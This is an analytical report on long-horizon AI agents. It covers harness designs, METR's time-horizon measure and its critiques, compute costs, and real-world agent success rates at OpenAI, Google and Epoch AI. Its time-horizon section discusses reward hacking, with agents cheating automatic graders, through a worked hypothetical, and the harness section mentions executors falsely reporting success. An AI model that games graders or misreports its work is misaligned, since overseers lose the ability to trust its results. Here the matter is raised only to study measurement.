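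Summarizing shortens the history itself. The table compares the 500-step run with its full history to the same run with a harness that replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary every 50 steps. Cached tokens are assumed to cost a tenth as much as new ones, and the cost of writing the summaries is left out.

| What the harness keeps | Largest context | Tokens processed | Cost with caching, in new tokens |
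|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 million | 250.5 million | 26 million |
| Summary every 50 steps | 110,000 | 30 million | 4 million |

Caching lowers the cost of the full history by about 90%, but the history still takes up a million tokens of the context window and remains hard to use. Chen and colleagues report that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near either end. Researchers call the general decline in performance as the context grows "context rot", and Ma and colleagues note that performance can fall sharply once a model has filled more than a certain share of its window. The accumulated history can therefore make a run less reliable long before it reaches the official limit.

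### Ways to carry a run forward

A harness summarizes old context by having the model write down the goal, the decisions so far and the open problems. The summary keeps the outline of the work but loses detail, and the model has to predict which details will matter. A summary that reads "fixed the login error" is little help if the agent later needs to know which of two fixes it chose. Chen and colleagues describe ACON, a system whose developers found that generic summaries drop details that later steps need. Another system, Context-Folding, condenses a subtask only after the agent has resolved it.

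An agent can also write notes to files or a database and look them up later. Notes survive a crash and preserve exact figures and wording, but they omit whatever the agent didn't record and help only if the agent finds the right entry. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that retrieval gets less reliable as irrelevant sessions pile up around the relevant one, well before the store is full. Notes can also be wrong, and an agent that trusts a wrong note will repeat the mistake.

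A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's files and conversation. After a crash or a bad change, the harness restores the copy and the agent continues from there. The agent loses everything after the checkpoint, including what it learned from the mistake. Restoring a copy also can't undo effects on the outside world. Wang and colleagues warn that in current frameworks, a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. Ordinary software prevents double payments by giving each request an identifying key. This may not work for an agent, because its model writes the request afresh and the second version may not match the first.

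A restart keeps the results so far but begins a new conversation. In Zhao's experiments, this restored most of the accuracy a model had lost over a long calculation, provided the result passed on was correct. However, unless the notes include why an approach was rejected, the model may waste time trying it again.

Several agents, each with its own context window, can divide the work and handle more material than one window holds. A crash may also stop only one of them. But the agents lose a shared understanding of the task, so two of them may edit the same program on incompatible assumptions. In 11 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error was in the agents' messages, delegation or handoffs. Dividing the work also saves little time when each step depends on the one before.

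The last remedy is to train the model during the run. The system turns recent experience into training examples, uses them to adjust the model's weights slightly, and continues with the updated model. This can preserve skills and general patterns without using the context window. But it doesn't reliably keep exact records, and an operator can't read or correct a change in the weights as easily as a note. New training can also damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

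### How much a harness adds to a fixed model

Ma and colleagues built several of these remedies into LongHorizon-Harness, which they released in August 2026. It works in rounds:

1. A manager reads the record of the task and defines the next subtask, including how to tell when it is complete. It has no direct access to the computer.
2. An executor carries out that subtask in a fresh context.
3. An auditor inspects the files and programs, which it may not change, and reports what the executor actually did.
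4. The manager updates the record from the audit, and the harness discards the executor's conversation.

The executor can't mark its own work as complete, so a false report of success should not enter the record. The harness also limits each run to 25 rounds, with 30 minutes per round for the executor and 5 minutes each for the manager and auditor, so no run can last longer than about 17 hours.

The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus, which was used in all three roles. WeaveBench has tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line, and OSWorld 2.0 has desktop tasks.

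| Benchmark | Without the harness | With the harness | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

Terminal-Bench gives the cleanest evidence, because success rose while token use fell. The WeaveBench gain is much larger, but Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the ordinary harness, Claude Code, would have done as well with 2.3 times as many tokens. On OSWorld, the gain is six more tasks out of 108, and the comparison isn't fair because the baseline is an official result from a setup in which the model took one action at a time, while LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line. The interface matters on this benchmark, since letting Claude Opus 4.7 send actions in batches raised its official score from 13.9% to 18.2%.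 With LongHorizon-Harness, Opus 4.7 completed 12 of 34 OSWorld tasks instead of 7, but that comparison has the same problem.

On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, Qwen's average score rose from 0.52 to 0.73 with the harness, and about 97% of the increase came from the six tasks on which it had scored almost nothing. Its average on the other 11 barely changed, and it did worse on 6 of the 17. In a solitaire game, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.41 while its token use rose from 12.5 million to 68.8 million. The harness seems to help mainly on runs that would otherwise fail almost completely. Some of the improvement may be luck, because a model that scores zero on one run of a task will often do better on the next.

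The stronger model, Opus 4.7, needed less help from the new harness. On the same 17 tasks, its score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 while its token use fell by a third, whereas Qwen's token use more than tripled. Ma and colleagues suggest that Opus satisfied the auditor in fewer rounds. Qwen with the new harness did slightly better than Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, but used about twice as many tokens.

The harness helped least on short analytical tasks and lowered the score in some of those categories. Ma and colleagues explain that an auditor can catch a wrong result but can't give the model a missing skill, such as designing the right algorithm. The results suggest that part of what looks like weak long-horizon reasoning is poor record-keeping, which developers can fix without retraining the model. But the tasks are fairly short, with the median OSWorld task taking a person about 1.6 hours, so these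 benchmarks don't show whether the same design could keep a project on course for weeks.

### Does a general agent need to learn on the job?

All these remedies except weight updates leave the model unchanged after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others hold that the key ability models lack is learning on the job. People often become useful at work only after months of practice and correction, while a model with fixed weights starts each session with the same skills. Others expect long context windows and good notes to be enough.

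The best argument for learning in the weights is that people can't put all of their skill into words. An editor who has worked with one author for a year can often predict the author's objections, but would struggle to write instructions that let a newcomer do the same. Notes can also outgrow the context window. An agent that records 5,000 tokens of lessons a day will have a million tokens after 200 working days, and reading them all would fill a million-token window before it starts work. It then has to choose what to read, and may miss the lesson it needs.

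On the other hand, a model can pick up a new pattern from examples in its context without changing its weights. Notes are also easier to manage than trained weights. A company can inspect them, delete a mistake and give the same file to a newer model. If it had trained the lessons into the old model instead, it might have to repeat the training on the newer one.

Forgetting is an obstacle to learning by updating a model's weights, but perhaps a manageable one. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which repeated fine-tuning made models worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge. Forgetting was worse in larger models within the tested range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Another study found that training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened instruction-following and safety behavior.

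Hou and colleagues also describe more encouraging results. Some apparent forgetting was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it properly to the task. When researchers mixed a little of the original data into further training, models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned new material with almost no loss on the old. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts, tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere. But most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems and trained them in planned stages, which is easier than learning from whatever happens at work.

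Chen and colleagues describe a middle option, SEAM, which stores experience in a small trainable module and leaves the main model unchanged. The module learns from successful runs and writes guidance for each new task. This avoids damaging the main model's skills, but the guidance still has to reach that model as text.

The two sides might disagree more about a whole job than about a single project. Notes can carry decisions and test results from one day to the next, but a year in a job involves habits and judgment that are harder to record. A good test would give the same model several months of simulated work, once with notes and once with weight updates, and spend the same amount on both. If the model did as well on new tasks with notes, learning in the weights would not be a separate requirement in the causal sense, although skill at writing and using notes still might be.

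### Supply and price of compute

Money and computing capacity also limit long runs, and both limits are changing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is higher because it uses Li's Inference Performance Index, which counts arithmetic speed but also memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal for agents with long histories. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

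Long contexts take up much of this capacity. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, depending on how long each request's context is. A harness that keeps contexts short therefore leaves room for many more agents on the same chips.

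Demand is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, which can't continue for long when capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts, and would raise the price of the best models.

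Supply looks less tight further ahead. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that hardware built from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of top-tier agents at once. If they ran nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye aren't sure there will be enough demand for all of them. With that much hardware, a shortage of chips is unlikely to end a single long run, though the operator may still decide that the run costs too much.

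Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% each quarter, or 13-fold per year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

If long runs became cheaper at the average rate, a run that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. By AISI's figures, a tenfold longer time horizon takes roughly 35 to 50 times the tokens, so the same budget would cover it in about a year and a half.

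However, Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science and game benchmarks, not projects that last for days. One reader commented that the price of finished work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and expected that price to fall much more slowly. Frontier models are also getting more expensive to run, by 3- to 18-fold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). The price of last year's performance can fall while the price of running the best current model rises, because the current model is larger or reasons for longer. An operator whose project is too hard for last year's models has to pay the rising price, at least until a cheaper model can do the same work.

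## What do time horizons measure, and how long are they now?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI model can complete, and recent reports put it at about a working week. That is the time a person would need for the task. The model's own run may be much shorter, so the time horizon doesn't directly measure endurance.

### From human times to a horizon

METR starts by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours, compared with two and a half hours for an ordinary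 average. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

The 2026 suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems. The shortest take a person a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Most come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can grade. A model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

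chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β is 0.6, the curve is flatter. The 50% horizon is still two hours, but the 80% horizon drops to 12 minutes and the chance on an eight-hour task rises to 30%.

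METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

### Difficulty, not running time

A model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents look up fewer things, and they often write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error. A task that takes a person all day may therefore take a model an hour or two and fewer steps.

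METR tries to leave out tasks that are long only because they contain many separate pieces of work. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, which real work often lacks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

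Time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, so a horizon means little unless the kind of task is specified. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models process images poorly. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

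### From minutes to half a day

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The leading models' time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023, the change of tasks shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. The new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

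| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

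The first five rows give the January estimates. In March, METR corrected a fitting error that had made every curve slightly too flat, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the leading time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. She doesn't take that figure literally, because the suite had few tasks left that the model couldn't do, and METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

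Near that limit, a few results can change the estimate a great deal, and passing more tasks can even lower it. When METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell because occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

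The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from excluding its high scores on RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

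Cheating makes the estimates less certain still. METR checks runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task as intended, and people review the suspicious ones. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, cheats its way past the grader in 30% and fails the other 30%. With a slope of 0.6, roughly what the two horizons of Opus 4.6 imply, a curve through that point gives three very different answers:

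| How the cheating runs count | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 26 hours |
| As successes | 70% | 66 hours |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures makes the most sense for measuring its ability to do the work, but may understate what it could have done without cheating.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The report's full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer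 than the original ones.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. The horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold per year, compared with a little more than threefold per year at the original seven-month doubling time.

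The new figure fits the earlier ones. Growing from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or just over six months at the new rate, and Opus 4.6 came out in February. The new figure also matches the top of Cotra's January forecast, in which she gave about a 20% chance that the leading horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of the year. But the suite has changed since then, and estimated task lengths are rough. In its earlier analysis, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160.

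The update also tested models' judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models show signs of progress on evaluation design. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The bar may be lower than practical usefulness, which would explain how a design could pass it and still be useless to METR.

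The models' results on evaluation design and argument scoring look more like weak judgment than an inability to keep going, much like the results on the research proposals in TASTE. Poor endurance could explain the weak evaluation design, since designing a good evaluation can take weeks, but the models also fell short at scoring arguments, which takes much less time.

Training is a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he wasn't surprised that models do worse on open-ended work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original suite and the work OpenAI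 employees assign. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons inside AI companies are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest.

### Statistical objections and METR's answers

METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It uses item-response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. It then lets the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI follow a flexible curve.

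The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. This means a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could explain part of the apparent speedup after 2023, because the leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It can't explain the later growth, which was all above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from one hour to 12 hours in about a year, doubling every three to four months.

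The estimates of how long tasks take people are another weak point. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores failed attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes these uncertainties and finds that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

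But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because an error that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time. If horizons of one, two and four hours are all 2.3 times too long, the true values are 26, 52 and 104 minutes, and they still double on the same dates.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. METR's own analysis points to an error in the opposite direction. When estimates are noisy, the tasks that seem longest are disproportionately those whose length somebody overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR thinks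 the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

METR concedes much of this. The main author who wrote about the measure's limitations says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. He still stands by the long-run rate of growth. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error at the long end would amount to only one doubling in 13.

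That defense is weaker for the recent acceleration, which covers a much smaller range. Time horizons rose from six minutes for GPT-4o to five hours for Opus 4.5, which is fewer than six doublings, so the same twofold error would matter more than twice as much. He mentions a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025, because humans haven't been timed on most of the longer tasks.

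The choice of a logistic curve seems to matter less than critics feared. A reply to shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, points out that many other curves also produce an exponential trend. METR tried about ten alternatives, and reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, well within the published intervals. The method that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks gave every model the same slope, so estimating a separate slope for each model may add noise. This is a good reason not to read much into the ratio between one model's 50% and 80% horizons.

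*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models of progress to the January 2026 data. The models fit about equally well but give very different forecasts, so a good fit to past data doesn't show which forecast is right.

METR also points to similar exponential growth in other domains. In a reply to readers of Transformer, a critic objects that those measurements have the same flaws as the original: annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks. If the critic is right, the agreement between domains is much weaker evidence for the trend than independent measurements would be.

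### Endurance or general difficulty?

METR's method measures a task's length by how long an expert takes to finish it, so two tasks of the same length can require different abilities. For example, a short proof and a software migration might each take an expert ten hours. The proof depends on an unusual idea, and the expert spends nine hours stuck before finding it. The migration has 60 ten-minute steps, each easy by itself but dependent on the ones before. A model that thinks of the idea immediately can finish the proof in a few minutes, but it can finish the migration only by keeping track of its earlier decisions and avoiding or repairing mistakes. Success on either task raises the model's measured horizon in the same way.

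It is unclear how much of METR's suite resembles the migration. METR's rule against tasks that split into independent pieces excludes the clearest cases of false length, but the proof passes that rule too. Longer tasks can also require more specialized knowledge, so a model may fail a 16-hour task because it lacks the knowledge to do one part of it. METR's curve uses only the final result, so it doesn't show whether a model lacked knowledge or lost track of the work.

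Some critics treat the horizon as ordinary benchmark accuracy in different units. According to shash42, accuracy on HCAST alone predicts the growth in horizons. This is not very surprising, because HCAST supplies 157 of the 228 tasks in the current suite and nearly all of the long ones. METR's author also describes the horizon as a way of converting benchmark performance into an intuitive comparison with people. The conversion is useful, but it doesn't add information about endurance.

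Scores from outside the suite give better evidence that horizons reflect general capability. Donahue (2026) compared horizons with a capability index for 14 reasoning models in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* and found that the index accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in horizons. If long tasks required an ability that other benchmarks don't capture, and models differed much in it, some models should have had much longer or shorter horizons than the index predicted. But 14 models is a small sample, and two separate abilities could have improved together.

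A long horizon is still evidence of some endurance, because a model that regularly completes tasks like METR's debugging example must be able to build on its earlier work. A short horizon is much harder to interpret, since the cause could be missing knowledge, poor planning or an early cutoff, as in AISI's tests with small token budgets.

The growth in horizons therefore shows that models can do harder and longer work, but not that they have gained a separate ability to keep going. METR could test for such an ability by recording how many dependent stages each task has and how hard the hardest stage is. If models did worse on tasks with more stages, even when human time and the hardest stage were the same, that would be evidence that length itself makes tasks harder. If some models' scores also fell much less with added stages than those of other models with equal scores on short tasks, endurance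 would start to look like a separate ability in the statistical sense.

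## Do long runs succeed in real work and research?

AI agents look less capable in ordinary work than on METR's tasks. In OpenAI's records, agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But in the same months, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in one case on the third day of a run.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

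OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do the work that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

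The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the method before OpenAI updated it for the November comparison. An AI agent classified coding sessions by whether they had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out probably favors the agents, because they do best at work with a clear outcome.

Unaided success is a strict standard. In the September analysis, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but this figure can include tasks they finished with some help.

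Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. Monitoring can go on for a long time, but each check hardly depends on the last, whereas serving code has many parts that must work together. We'd expect this difference if dependent steps were the hard part of long work, though serving code may simply require more skill.

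OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from one-fifth of the delegated work to two-fifths, and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

Selection can also lower success rates. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the share of users who requested work that would take a person more than an hour rose to 70.2% between December 2025 and May 2026. Requests for more than eight hours of work grew fastest, from a low base. If researchers also chose harder tasks of a given length as agents improved, the success rates would understate the improvement.

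Agents' total running time is weak evidence of whether they can sustain a project. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October. But more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so short parallel runs could account for much of this time. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

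Google has also published internal figures. Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't separate changes that an engineer half rewrote from those where an engineer corrected a single instruction, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates.

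### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work and held them to the standard it sets for employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new hire, and one attempt per task with no human help.

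*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's capability index, and none met the employee standard.

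In one of its failures, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, a mistake also familiar from evaluations of long runs. More time would not have helped unless it had also checked its setup for errors.

Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but it put so much into a graphic that the point was hard to see. In general, models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required them to infer a standard from examples or decide what was worth doing.

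The test has only 11 tasks, and Epoch AI removed one that a model had learned to do. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always make the remaining work look hard to automate, but it is still useful for showing what models can't do yet.

Partial scores can also make work look closer to finished than it is. The company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most leading models scored 85% to 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Small failure rates on individual requirements could add up to this gap. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 88% of the time will meet all ten only 28% of the time. Low completion rates in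 real work therefore don't by themselves show that models lack a separate ability to keep going.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam compares the companies' internal results with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He takes models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converts them into METR horizons. At 80% success, these are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which he takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones.

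Naam also estimates that the leading horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He argues that real work is much messier than benchmarks, and that the gap is growing because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

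An 80% horizon of 12 minutes can be consistent with agents completing 46% of tasks that last two to four hours. Success in OpenAI's data falls slowly as tasks get longer, which puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% horizon. The table shows the results of drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two published success rates, with the tasks in each group placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The last two rows assume that some delegated tasks were impossible.

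| Success rates used | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, if 15% of tasks were impossible | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes |
| October, if 30% of tasks were impossible | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. It hardly grew between March and October, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is still fast, but slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest results. The 80% figures are less certain because they are well below two hours, the lower limit of the shorter group of tasks.

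One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that ECI may be the wrong index, because an index that includes mathematics could overstate the software ability of a model that is unusually good at mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. However, the gap doesn't depend on the index, because METR's own 50% horizon for recent models, about 40 hours, is still about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

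Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it can't access, or to find an improvement that doesn't exist. METR tries to use tasks that can be solved, while a company's records include whatever people ask for. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about five times as long as the October figures suggest. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can complete 80% of the full set, however short the tasks are.

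The share of impossible tasks is unknown. It can't be above 21% for monitoring training runs, because agents completed 79% of those tasks, but it could be higher for other work. Impossible tasks could explain a large part of the gap at 80% success. They explain less of the gap at 50% success, where assuming that 30% of tasks were impossible reduces the ratio from 18 to 7.

The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This matters for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company with the longest horizon of any model. It doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with a benchmark estimate for the same models.

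Public scores also give little sign of a large lead at the time. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score of 169, and Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic pulled ahead in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174.

The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The measure therefore doesn't settle whether long runs succeed in real work. A task on which an engineer corrected Claude twice could count as led by Claude, but not as an unaided success in OpenAI's figures.

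### Proofs found over days

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved several problems that had resisted experts for years. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions involving three variables each. Most computer scientists had expected the time needed to solve it to grow exponentially with the number of variables. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each proved otherwise. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

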